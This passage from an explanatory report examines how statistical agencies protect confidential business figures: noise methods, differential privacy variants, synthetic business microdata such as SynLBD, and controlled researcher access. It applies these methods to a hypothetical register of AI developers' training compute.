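| Two use 900 GWh each and the rest match the average | 2,960 GWh | 3,760 GWh |

Only the first row is certain, and only as a minimum. The 40 reports alone can't establish a maximum, because the missing sites may include a very large one. A list of the missing sites with their approximate capacities would narrow the range far more than a few extra reports from small sites.

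For the whole EU, scaling up the reported 14 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of GWh) to account for missing sites gives about 40 TWh. But Germany supplied 44 percent of the reports, and its sites are smaller than average. Scaling up each country separately gives about 49 TWh, even without counting the six countries missing from the data. Of this, 19 TWh comes from Ireland and Sweden, where the estimate for 226 sites is based on reports from only 25.

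Both figures are well below the 68 TWh that the International Energy Agency estimates EU data centres used in 2024, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. The gap shows that researchers shouldn't treat the reporting sites as a representative sample. It doesn't prove that the missing sites are unusually large, because the estimate is for a later year and may include smaller sites.

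The analysts' explanations suggest why the missing reports aren't random. Some governments submitted data late or had trouble setting up a collection system. Colocation operators often lacked figures that belong to their customers, and contracts could stop them from sharing the figures they did have. The industry association adds that countries that haven't put the directive into national law probably have no penalties for failing to report.

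Voluntary reporting causes a different bias. Sites of 100 to 500 kW had a slightly better average PUE than the next band up, although larger sites are generally more efficient. The analysts think this is because most of those small sites didn't have to report, and those that reported anyway were more ambitious about efficiency.

With six AI developers, it would matter much more which company was missing. If only F failed to report, the regulator's data would still cover 98 percent of the training compute. If only A failed to report, the data would cover half.

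### Public labels for single sites

The Commission has since decided to publish some information about individual sites. Its draft rating scheme, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), came out in March. The final version followed on September 21, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027.

Every site that reports will get a public electronic label. The label grades the site's PUE and WUE from A to G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*. An A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and a G means a PUE above 1.9. The label also covers renewable and nuclear energy. Mondaq's *Data Centres* describes the nuclear energy indicators as the main addition to the final version.

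The draft amends Article 5(5) so that the information on a label is no longer confidential, but only as it appears there. Everything else about a site stays confidential. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the final scheme does not provide for publishing each site's total electricity use, the figure that matters most for a local grid.

Labels could make the national totals more revealing if the Commission keeps publishing those totals in the same form. The public can look up every label, so it will know which sites reported. If Latvia still had only one reporting site, anyone could use its label to find out which data centre the country's energy total describes.

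In a country with two reporting sites, a reader might be able to calculate the energy use of each. Suppose that the country's total is 50 GWh, its weighted average PUE is 1.30, and the labels show PUEs of 1.20 and 1.60. If the first site used x GWh, then

1.20x + 1.60 × (50 − x) = 1.30 × 50, so x = 37.5.

The second site used the other 12.5 GWh. This calculation works because the Commission weights the average by energy use, which is the confidential figure. It requires the labels to show the PUE itself as well as the grade, as National Law Review's description suggests. The published average is rounded to two decimal places, which still places the first site's energy use between 36.9 and 38.1 GWh. Rounding to one decimal place would widen that range to between 31 and 44 GWh, and researchers comparing countries would lose little.

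## Adding noise to figures about employers

The European Commission publishes exact totals for data centres. American statisticians have long had the option of adding noise to figures about businesses before publishing them. Most work on this method concerns two sets of tables.

County Business Patterns (CBP), from the Census Bureau, gives the number of establishments, jobs and payroll dollars in each county and industry. An establishment is a single place of business, such as one restaurant in a chain. *County Business Patterns Methodology* reports more than 6 million establishments that are their company's only location and more than 2 million that belong to larger companies. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses records that employers must file for unemployment insurance and covers over 10 million establishments.

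Data on employers are extremely skewed. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated County Business Patterns data in which the median establishment had 2 employees, the mean was 17 and the largest had 19,589. A single hospital or large retailer often provides most of the jobs in a rural area. Rivals most want to know about these big employers, and economists most need them in the data. Suppressing figures works badly for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60 percent of the 3.6 million figures in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025).

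### A secret factor for each employer

County Business Patterns has used multiplicative noise for decades, according to the Economic Innovation Group. The Census Bureau multiplies each record's figures, such as sales or payroll, by a single random factor for that record before adding up the tables. The noise changes many published totals by a few percent at most.

Suppose a regulator did this to the example register, moving each developer's compute up or down by 10 percent at random. A's 50 would become 45 or 55, B's 25 would become 22.5 or 27.5, and so on. The errors partly cancel, and the total of 100 would typically be off by

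0.1 × √(50² + 25² + 12² + 8² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 5.8.

If the same 100 units came from 100 equal companies, the typical error would be only 1. The method therefore barely changes a total when many employers contribute to it, and distorts it more when one employer dominates, which is when that employer needs protection.

Multiplying all of an employer's figures by the same random factor protects small employers poorly. Changing an ice-cream shop's headcount of 3 by up to 10 percent gives a figure between 2.7 and 3.3, which anyone can round to 3. The factor also cancels out of ratios. If a county has only one hospital, dividing its published payroll by its published headcount gives the hospital's true average pay. Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation of this kind of noise on QCEW data, which found that it protected small cells too little and significantly distorted large totals.

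### Differential privacy and its trouble with giants

Multiplicative noise comes with no statement of how much an intruder could still learn. Differential privacy starts with that statement. A procedure M that turns confidential data into a published result is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. Suppose an intruder thinks there is an even chance that a certain company is in the data. With ε = 1, no published result can make the intruder more than 73 percent sure, because e ÷ (1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

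The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one record can change the result. A count of people has a sensitivity of 1, since one person changes the count by one. A standard method is to draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and set its scale to the sensitivity divided by ε. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale, so at ε = 1 a town's published population would typically be off by one or two people.

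With the register, one record can change the result by 50. To cover A, the regulator needs a noise scale of 50 ÷ ε, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 71 on a total of 100. The published total would be negative about one time in 15. Raising ε to 10 would cut the standard deviation to 7, but e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee would not prevent the intruder from becoming practically certain.

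The regulator could cap each company's contribution instead. With a cap of 10, the sensitivity is 10 and the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 14. But A, B and C would each count as 10, so the noise would be added to a total of 43 instead of 100. The capped total would also stay at 43 if A doubled its compute, so researchers could not use it to follow the industry's growth.

Larger datasets can have the same problem. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023) calculated that the error for sums of 1,000 heavily skewed records was prohibitively large, even with the best possible cap.

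### Weaker guarantees for larger employers

Seeman and colleagues respond by letting the strength of the guarantee vary with the size of the record. They use a variant of differential privacy that adds normally distributed noise. It measures each record's privacy loss as ρ (rho), the sensitivity squared divided by twice the noise variance, and a higher ρ means weaker protection.

The agency picks a threshold, say 50 employees, and splits every larger establishment into pieces of at most that size. It adds noise as if each piece were a separate establishment. If an unsplit establishment has a privacy loss of ρ, one split into k pieces has a loss of k² × ρ, so an establishment with 150 employees has three pieces and a loss of 9ρ. No employer's figures are capped, and the total has no systematic error.

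The table applies this to the register with a threshold of 5 units and ρ = 0.5, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 5.

| Developer | Training compute | Pieces | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 12.5 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 5 leaves a total of 100 accurate enough for most research. But removing A from the data would change the total by ten standard deviations, so the noise doesn't hide A's presence. It does add an error of about 10 units either way to B's estimate of A's compute.

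The agency can publish the splitting rule, and each company can use it to look up its own loss. The agency can't publish the losses themselves, because A's loss would reveal that A had ten pieces, and therefore between 45 and 50 units.

Seeman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, a US Department of Agriculture survey of cattle, and artificial CBP records from the Census Bureau. On the simulated data with ρ = 1, they could get a median error of 10 percent with a loss above 1 for fewer than 1 percent of records. On the CBP records, they calculated totals for each county's industries that had at least 100 establishments, and compared splitting with caps of 100, 300 and 1,000 employees. None of the caps came close to reasonable errors for jobs or payroll, while splitting produced far smaller errors. A splitting threshold of 100 employees left about 97 percent of establishments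 whole.

The squared loss gets out of hand for the very largest. Finley and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 10 employees, an establishment with 10,000 has a loss a million times that of one with 5. They propose two ways to make the loss grow more slowly:

- Take a root or logarithm of the total, add normal noise to that, and then undo the transformation. With a fourth root and the settings in their example, the loss is 0.3 for an establishment with 5 employees and 12.5 for one with 10,000.
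- Add noise directly to the total, but draw it from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. Even a large change in the total could then be due to chance.

They tried both on 323,402 establishments in 1,095 combinations of county and industry, and set ordinary normal noise to give the median establishment a loss of 1. Their formulas imply that the largest establishment would then have a loss of about 96 million with ordinary noise, and at most 58 with the most slowly growing of their fat-tailed distributions. These two kinds of noise produced comparable errors, but the logarithm did badly, with at least three-quarters of its errors above 10 percent for totals of every size. The settings came from the confidential data, as the study acknowledges, so an agency would have to choose them another way.

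Cutting the privacy loss from 96 million to 58 is a great improvement, but a loss of 58 still gives very weak protection. The noise in that test had a standard deviation of 1.4 jobs, which is too little to hide an employer with 19,589 jobs.

The Census Bureau aimed to use this approach to protect the 2022 County Business Patterns (CBP) figures with differential privacy, according to its *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023). The plan combined per-record guarantees with a second layer of noise that is not differentially private. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against noise then ruled out both this plan and the older multiplicative factors. The Census Bureau has marked its description of the per-record research as no longer current and is evaluating alternatives. In *“Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26) and Its Impact*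 (2026), APDU, an association of people who use public data, says it expects the order to change which CBP figures are available. The order does not cover the QCEW, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces it, belongs to the Labor Department.

### Hiding the size of an employer instead of its existence

Differential privacy compares the data with and without a record, so it hides whether the record is there. Webb and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to hide for businesses. A shop advertises its existence because it needs customers, and the QCEW is a census, so everyone knows it includes every employer. Membership of a register of frontier developers is also no secret when people in the field can name all six. To hide whether A is on the list, the regulator has to hide all 50 of its units. If the list is public, the regulator needs to hide only whether A has 50 units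 or, say, 40.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every report. Everyone may know that A is a frontier developer but not whether it reported an incident this year, so in a count of companies with incidents, whether A is included is confidential.

The definition that Webb and colleagues propose, Gaussian establishment differential privacy, puts a range around each employer's true figure and makes it hard to tell apart any two values within that range. The agency makes two choices. The distance γ (gamma) sets the width of the range, which for a figure x runs from

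(√x − γ)² to (√x + γ)².

The strength μ (mu) sets how hard it is to tell two values in the range apart. This is guaranteed to be at least as hard as deciding whether a single random number came from a normal distribution centered on 0 or one centered on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. If μ = 1, an intruder who accepts a 5 percent risk of rejecting the first value when it is true will detect the second value, when that is true, at most 26 percent of the time.

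The square root gives large employers a range that is wider in absolute terms but narrower in percentage terms. Older rules, such as the p-percent rule, aim to give every employer the same percentage protection, which corresponds to using a logarithm. The table compares the study's ranges for a γ of 0.5 with square roots and a γ of 0.1 with logarithms.

| True number of employees | Range with a square root | Range with a logarithm |
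|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 to 5.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 36 | 30.2 to 42.2 | 32.6 to 39.8 |
| 360 | 341 to 379 | 326 to 398 |
| 36,000 | 35,811 to 36,190 | 32,574 to 39,786 |

The last row is about the size of Disneyland Resort in California, which tells the public that it has about 36,000 employees. If that figure is rounded to the nearest thousand, the public already knows the headcount to within 500. A range of several thousand on either side would spoil the statistics to protect something the company doesn't treat as secret. Webb and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using the square root. An outsider could estimate an employer's size by asking a random sample of local residents where they work. The error in that estimate grows with the square root of the number of employees, so the range roughly matches the error a determined outsider would face without the release.

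### The test on real employment data

The simplest way to meet the definition is to take the square root of a total, add normal noise with a standard deviation of γ ÷ μ, and publish the result. Users can square it to return to the original scale. The amount of noise on that scale depends on the true total, so the agency can't publish that amount exactly, and users have to estimate it.

Webb and colleagues also designed a mechanism whose noise level the agency can publish. It produces a noisy figure for every establishment and uses it to set an upper limit that the true figure will almost certainly not exceed. It then adds normally distributed noise to each total, in proportion to the range around the highest limit in that total's group. Because the limits come from figures that are already noisy, publishing the noise level reveals nothing more.

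They tested both mechanisms on confidential QCEW data for one state, which they could not name. They used γ = 0.5 and an overall μ of about 2.28, which raises the intruder's maximum success rate in the earlier example from 26 percent to 74 percent. They then built a set of establishment records that fitted the noisy answers as closely as possible, and compared totals from those records with the true totals.

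| Error in the number of jobs | Square-root mechanism | Mechanism with publishable noise |
|---|---|---|
| State total | −6,198 | −118 |
| Median county total | −252 | −11 |
| Average county total | −4,604 | −4,331 |

With either mechanism, the figures for all but the smallest groups were within 3 percent of the true ones. The average error for counties was much larger than the median error, so a few counties must have had very large errors.

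The state total was too low by 6,198 jobs, partly because the fitting procedure gave too much weight to answers that were too low. The procedure gives more weight to answers with less noise. With the square-root mechanism, it has to estimate the noise level from the answers themselves, so an answer that happens to be too low also looks more precise than it is. This bias largely disappears when the procedure is given the true noise level.

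Outsiders can't check the confidential data, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test on artificial data for New Jersey, with 208,868 establishments, and Rhode Island, with 25,420. Adding enough ordinary noise to hide the presence of the largest establishment made the figures "fairly useless". The mechanism with publishable noise did better on job counts, especially for whole states, while the square-root mechanism did better on wages by industry, where a single employer is more likely to dominate.

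### The 2025 definition on six developers

To apply the definition to the register, the regulator has to choose γ. Webb and colleagues suggest basing it on how accurate public information already is. With γ = 1, the range for A's 50 units is 37 to 65, or about 30 percent either way, similar to Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's computing capacity. The range is 16 to 36 for B's 25 units and 0.2 to 5.8 for F's 2. The choice of γ depends on the unit of measurement, so a regulator that counted in tenths of a unit would need a larger γ to get the same ranges.

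Take μ = 1 as well. The square root of the total is 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the regulator draws +0.5 and publishes 10.5. The best estimate of the total is then 10.5² − 1 ≈ 109, where subtracting 1 corrects a small bias from squaring. The 95 percent interval is

(10.5 − 1.96)² ≈ 73 to (10.5 + 1.96)² ≈ 155.

The estimate has a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 71 under ordinary differential privacy at ε = 1. The ordinary version also hides whether A exists, so the two settings don't offer the same protection.

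B learns very little from this. After subtracting its own 25 units and between 17.5 and 32.5 for the four smaller companies, it can conclude only that A has between about 16 and 112. A public estimate accurate to within 30 percent would already place A between 35 and 65. But researchers gain little either, because adding up equally accurate public estimates for all six companies would put the total between 70 and 130, a narrower range than the official one.

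Because A makes up half of the total, the regulator can't blur A's figure without blurring the total too. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would require μ = 4, and the guarantee would then allow an intruder to tell A's figure of 50 from 37 or 65 up to 99 percent of the time.

The mechanism with publishable noise would be less accurate here than the square-root mechanism. Suppose that the regulator uses μ = 1 for the companies' noisy figures and μ = 1 for the total, and that A's noisy figure happens to be exactly right. A's upper limit would be about 100, twice its true compute, and the noise on the total would have a standard deviation of 19. With the same overall protection, the square-root mechanism's noise would have a standard deviation of about 14. The mechanism with publishable noise did so well for a state with hundreds of thousands of employers because the largest employer is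 a small part of the total.

The state incident summaries had the problem that two releases can be safe separately but not together. The definition does solve this, because the strengths combine in a predictable way. If two agencies each publish a figure with μ = 1 using the same γ, the combined μ is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4, whatever the figures are. This matters for the QCEW because 54 bodies, including every state, own parts of the data and can each publish their own statistics. Webb and colleagues warn that under suppression, one state's extra tables could expose an employer in another state.

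The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a company with ten establishments gets weaker protection as a whole. A regulator should therefore treat each developer as a single record. If every training run were its own record, the developer with the most runs would get the least protection.

### Conclusions from noisy figures

When an agency publishes the size of its noise, researchers can include it in their calculations like any other source of error. Suppose that a year after publishing 10.5 on the square-root scale, the regulator publishes 13.0, so that estimated total compute rises from about 109 to 168. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference of 2.5 has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The 95 percent interval for the difference is −0.3 to 5.3, which includes zero, so a researcher can't be sure that the industry grew. But if the second figure were 20, which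 would mean an estimated rise of roughly fourfold, the difference would be nearly seven standard deviations and the researcher could be confident of growth. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about that fast, so even a very noisy total could be useful for tracking growth.

Regressions need a different correction. Suppose that among a large number of developers, every additional 10 units of compute really brought one more incident a year, and that their compute figures varied as much as the register's, with a variance of about 280. If the published figures contain noise with a variance of 100, a standard regression will find a slope that is too flat by a factor of

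280 ÷ (280 + 100) ≈ 0.74.

The researcher would find 0.74 incidents for every 10 units. The noise spreads the developers out along the compute axis without changing their incident counts, so the relationship looks weaker than it is. A researcher who knows the noise variance can divide the estimated slope by 0.74, which gives the right slope on average. The corrected estimate is less precise than one from the original data, and the researcher can calculate by how much.

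Researchers can't correct for the noise if the agency keeps the noise level secret, as it might with multiplicative factors to keep intruders from exploiting it. A researcher who finds a slope of 0.74 can't tell whether compute has a weak effect on incidents or a strong effect that the noise has made look weaker. A confidence interval that ignores the noise will be too narrow, and the researcher won't know how much to widen it. Differential privacy avoids this problem because the agency can publish the exact method for generating the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as the random draws stay secret.

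### The largest companies get the least protection

Webb and colleagues criticize the per-record methods for giving larger businesses strictly weaker guarantees than smaller ones, which they think policymakers would find hard to justify. A regulator would have to tell A that its confidentiality guarantee is a hundred times weaker than E's. This is especially awkward because the largest company has the most to lose from disclosure, and its cooperation may matter most.

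Finley and colleagues defend weaker privacy guarantees for larger employers, arguing that large firms often have to make public statements about the same figures, so further disclosure harms them less. They also argue that guarantees that weaken slowly with size still give the largest employers some real protection. Seeman and colleagues add that society may expect less privacy for a large organization than for a small one.

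The definition from Webb and colleagues gives every employer the same μ, but some inequality remains. Disneyland's range is about half a percent either side of its true size, while the ice-cream shop's runs from half its true size to well above it. They respond that the difference matches what outsiders can already learn about each employer, and that large employers get more protection in absolute numbers.

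The argument is good for a resort that publishes its headcount, but weaker for frontier developers, which often publish nothing about their training compute. Even with Epoch AI's confident estimates, A could be anywhere from 17 to 150 units. To match just the lower end of that range, the regulator would need γ = 3, which puts A between about 17 and 101. At μ = 1, the standard deviation of the total would then be about 61, nearly as large as the 71 from ordinary differential privacy.

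## Artificial business records: the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database

A noisy total helps only researchers whose question the agency anticipated. Others need individual records that they can sort, compare and use in their own models. Agencies rarely release such records for businesses, but the US Census Bureau and several academic partners released artificial ones. They fitted statistical models to the Bureau's confidential history of American business establishments, then used the models to generate invented establishments. According to *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata* (Kinney, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), these were the first individual business records that the United States had made public.

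The Longitudinal Business Database is a yearly census of establishments that goes back to 1976 and has more than 20 million records. Its artificial version, SynLBD, has 21 million records for 1976 to 2000. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* page still lists SynLBD as an experimental product.

### From real establishments to invented ones

The team kept each establishment's real industry and created artificial values for everything else it published: the years the establishment opened and closed, whether it belonged to a company with several locations, and its annual employment and payroll. The public file leaves out locations and doesn't show which establishments belong to the same firm.

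The invented values have to fit together, since a bakery that closed in 1980 can't have employees in 1985. The team therefore modelled the variables one at a time, and each model took account of the variables before it. Within an industry, the order was:

1. The opening year.
2. The closing year, given the opening year.
3. Whether the establishment belongs to a company with several locations, given both years.
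4. Employment and payroll, one year at a time, given the previous year's values.

Suppose a bakery's employment is typically 2 plus 0.9 times the previous year's, give or take 3. An invented bakery with 10 employees last year should have about 11 this year. The computer adds a random error to that figure, and might write 8 or 14, because otherwise every bakery with 10 employees would change in the same way. The 0.9 is itself an estimate, so the computer can first draw a slope from the plausible range, say 0.88, and then use it to draw the employment figure. *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (National Academies, 2024), a report on protecting a large household survey, describes this two-stage draw as a way to carry the model's own uncertainty into the artificial records.

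To test disclosure risk, the team checked how often an invented opening year matched the real one. If the artificial file gives 1984 as a bakery's opening year, an intruder might guess that the real bakery opened in 1984. The file is fairly safe if that guess is correct only slightly more often than a guess based on the opening years of all bakeries. The Census Bureau's disclosure reviewers and the Internal Revenue Service then approved the release.

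The Census Bureau has been researching a differentially private version that would cover more recent years and possibly include locations. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against random noise seems to rule it out.

### Full and partial synthesis

Statisticians call SynLBD partially synthetic because some of its values are real. According to NISS, a statistics institute that worked on the project, the models replace every variable except industry and geography.

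Suppose an agency surveys 1,000 of a city's 50,000 households. In full synthesis, it treats the other 49,000 as households whose answers are missing, uses a model to fill those answers in, and publishes a sample of the invented records. None of the 1,000 real respondents appears in the file. In partial synthesis, the agency publishes records for the same 1,000 households but replaces their incomes, or the ages and postcodes that could identify them. It can also replace values only for the households most at risk, which distorts the data less but gives the others less protection.

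The label "fully synthetic" can mislead. The National Academies report applies it to a related product, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, because a model generated all its variables. But the records still correspond to participants in SIPP, the Census Bureau's survey of household income and benefits. The National Academies also point out that generating every value for the original sample, without using information on the wider population, is a special case of partial synthesis. Researchers need to know how the agency made the file because fully and partially synthetic data call for different formulas.

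### Combining several copies

Every artificial file is partly the result of chance. An agency can show how much by generating several copies, so that researchers can see how far their results change from one to the next. With m copies, a researcher runs the same analysis on each and averages the m estimates. Two other numbers give the uncertainty:

- u is the average of the m estimated variances, where a variance is the square of the standard error that the software reports.
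- b is the variance of the m estimates around their own average.

The total variance of the averaged estimate is then

u + b/m for partially synthetic data, and

(1 + 1/m) × b − u for fully synthetic data.

Reiter set out the rule for partial synthesis in 2003, and Raghunathan and colleagues set out the rule for full synthesis that year. With partial synthesis, the copies describe the same establishments as the real file, so u already measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample. The researcher only has to add the effect of the random draws, which shrinks as the number of copies grows. With full synthesis, each copy is a fresh sample of invented households, so the spread between copies combines the agency's uncertainty about the population with random variation from drawing each new sample. The formula subtracts u to remove most of that random variation.

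Suppose that a researcher uses five partially synthetic copies to estimate how many more employees an establishment has if it belongs to a chain. The copies give 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, an average of 11, and u is 2. Then

b = (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5, and the total variance is 2 + 2.5/5 = 2.5.

The standard error is about 1.6, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 7.9 to 14.1. The wrong formula would give a variance of 1.2 × 2.5 − 2 = 1, and so a standard error of 1, making the result look much more precise than it is. A researcher who used only the first copy, treating it as real data, would report 9 with a standard error of 1.4, when the true standard error is √(2 + 2.5) ≈ 2.1.

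The full rule can also fail by giving a negative variance, which is impossible. If b were 1.5, for example, it would give 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. This happens more easily with few copies. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2016), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, derived other variance formulas that work even with a single copy, for large samples of completely synthesised data.

Neither rule corrects for a bad model. If the agency's model leaves out a relationship, every copy will lack it, and the copies may all give nearly the same wrong answer.

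### Attacks on artificial tables

Releasing more synthetic copies helps researchers average out the randomness in each one, but it helps intruders do the same. Even a single copy can reveal confidential information, because a model that follows the real data too closely may reproduce some of its records. The most unusual records are the most likely to reappear.

A common test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the data used to build the model. This matters less for a census of businesses, since everyone knows that a large factory is in it. For AI, it would matter most for training runs that a developer hasn't announced. A rival that suspected such a run could build a record of it and test whether the regulator's data had included that run.

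Sellers of synthetic data often use a simpler check called distance to closest record. They measure the distance from each artificial record to the most similar real record used to build the model, then do the same for real records that the model never saw. The data pass if the artificial records are no closer to the originals than the unseen records are. The comparison usually uses one summary number, such as the distance that 5 percent of the records fall below.

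Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, argue that such checks are not an adequate safeguard. The checks are not based on a formal definition of privacy, and they test one file at a time, while many products now let customers query the model itself and generate as many files as they like. The summary number can also hide the worst cases. In a file of 1,000 artificial records, the 5 percent mark depends on the 50 closest. If one of the other 950 became an exact copy of the largest company's record, the mark would hardly move and the file could still pass.

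Publishing the scores also leaks information, because the seller calculates them from the confidential records without adding noise. An attacker who can repeatedly generate files and see each file's score can use the scores to search for real records. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that about half of the leading vendors rely entirely on such measures, and researchers used them to assess synthetic cancer records for the European Commission.

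Ganev and De Cristofaro prefer differential privacy because its limit on disclosure holds no matter how many files someone generates from the model. With six developers, it would reduce accuracy at least as much as it did for a single total, because it would have to protect several quantities in the model.

### Rerunning the code on the real records

Researchers could check their SynLBD results by sending their code to the Census Bureau, where staff ran it on the confidential records and compared the answers. The usual measure of agreement is the overlap between the two confidence intervals. If the real data give an interval from 2 to 6 and the artificial data give 4 to 12, the intervals share a length of 2, which is half of the first and a quarter of the second. The overlap is the average of these fractions, 0.375. Identical intervals score 1, and intervals that don't touch score 0.

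*Using containers for analysis validation at scale* (Vilhuber, 2024) reports results for six requests, the first four for SynLBD and the last two for the SIPP Synthetic Beta. Vilhuber, a Cornell economist, helped run the system that researchers used.

| Request | Average overlap | Three-quarters of results scored no higher than |
|---|---|---|
| User A, first | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| User A, second | 0.10 | 0.00 |
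| User B | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| User C | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| User D | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| User E | 0.39 | 0.56 |

User B could have published from the artificial data with little harm. In user A's second request, at least three-quarters of the intervals from the artificial data didn't overlap the real ones. Neither user could have told from the artificial data alone whether their results were close to the real ones. Six requests are too few to tell how often SynLBD works, and people who ask for a check may not be typical. Still, researchers seem to have been cautious, because almost none of the published articles used estimates from the artificial data.

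A model can erase a finding, as happened when the economists Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan studied how much wives earn compared with their husbands. Several sources showed a sharp break in the number of couples at the point where the wife starts to earn more than half of the couple's income. The SIPP Synthetic Beta showed no break, but it reappeared when the Census Bureau ran the same code on the confidential records. The models used to generate the synthetic data had presumably smoothed it over because they weren't designed to allow for a break at 50 percent. The National Academies state the general condition that the agency's model must include, as special cases, all the models that researchers will later run.

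### The Cornell server

The first version of this checking system opened around 2007 on a server at Cornell University. Researchers logged in remotely, wrote their code using the artificial data, and told the Census Bureau when it was ready. Staff moved the code to a secure system, ran it on the confidential records, checked the output against the disclosure rules, and sent back what they could release. SynLBD became available on the server in 2011.

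The system had about 300 registered users by the end, but many only tried out the data. In a preliminary report, *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, Vilhuber and Abowd (2015) counted 79 SynLBD projects. Researchers on five of them had asked for a check on the real data. The reviewers had turned down 21 of 100 applications because the artificial file couldn't support the project. Eleven of those applicants wanted geography and six wanted information on whole firms, both of which the team had left out.

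Staff spent a lot of time fixing researchers' code. Some researchers typed in intermediate results from the artificial data instead of having the program calculate them, so the program gave wrong answers or failed on the real records. Most requests also asked for more results than the disclosure rules allowed. In the early years, researchers still got their answers within weeks. Later, the Census Bureau introduced new disclosure procedures but did not build them into the checking process, and waits grew much longer. The last public version of the server shut down in 2022.

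The service continues in another form for the SIPP Synthetic Beta. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, researchers with an approved application download the files to their own computers and can have their final results checked for free, in as little as seven business days if nothing goes wrong. The Census Bureau strongly urges them not to publish anything it hasn't checked.

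Two proposals would reduce the work of checking. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, is developing a server that would run a researcher's code on confidential data automatically and add differentially private noise to the answer. Its prototype produces only simple tables from a public file of tax records. Vilhuber suggests having researchers package their code and software in a "container", a single file that runs the same way on any computer. The agency could then test the code on an open machine before running it on the real records. A person or program would still have to review each answer before release, and Vilhuber thinks this is probably the main bottleneck.

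A verification server would release less, because it runs the analysis on both sets of data and returns only a measure of how well the results agree, such as the overlap. User A would have learned not to trust the estimates, but not what the correct ones were. This measure still comes from confidential records, so the agency may have to add noise to it.

### Research data centres

Researchers who need more than artificial data can apply to work on the real records in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, in a secure room or through a remote connection. They can use whatever methods they like and see unusual cases that a model would smooth over. Before any results leave, staff check for those based on too few companies and require rounding. They also limit the number of results, because a reader could subtract one table from another to work out a single company's figures.

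Access through the data centres is slow and expensive. By 2014, six users of the Cornell server were waiting for approval of a data centre project, on average 516 days after they had started using the artificial data. Vilhuber's closest proxy for the data centres' output was the Census Bureau's working paper series, in which he counted 241 papers over five years. Over the same period, one archive of public census and survey data led to nearly 5,000 publications.

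An AI regulator would have a much smaller file to protect but harder decisions about which results to release. A researcher in the room would see all six developers' figures and could hardly forget them. The regulator would have to rely on contracts and penalties to keep that knowledge from reaching a rival if the researcher later took a job there. Any result the researcher wanted to publish would have to pass the same tests as a table, since developer B could learn as much from a total of 100 in a journal article as from the same total in a table.

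### Vetted researchers in the European Union

The data centres hold records that the government already has. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act allows a regulator to require online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to open their own non-public data to researchers. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025.

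To get a company's data, a researcher must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to children or to elections. The law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, describes the steps. The researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the company's home country makes the full assessment. If it approves, it sends the company a reasoned request for the data. The company can ask for changes, and the dispute may go to mediation. After granting access, the regulator keeps monitoring the researcher and can withdraw access at any time.

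Companies mainly object that the data may contain trade secrets, but the law doesn't let them refuse on that ground alone. A company can ask the regulator to amend the request if access would seriously weaken the protection of confidential information or the security of its service, and must then propose another way to provide suitable data. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), another law firm's summary, the regulator must also consider trade secrets when it decides how the researcher will get access. It might, for example, allow the work only in a secure environment. This is better than the blanket secrecy of the data-centre database because the regulator weighs each claim for a particular dataset and researcher, though it also gives companies several chances to delay.

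It has hardly been tested. When Matheson wrote in 2026, the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the large platforms, had not yet issued a request and had reportedly rejected one application. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access to data, but Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access at issue was to data that was already public.

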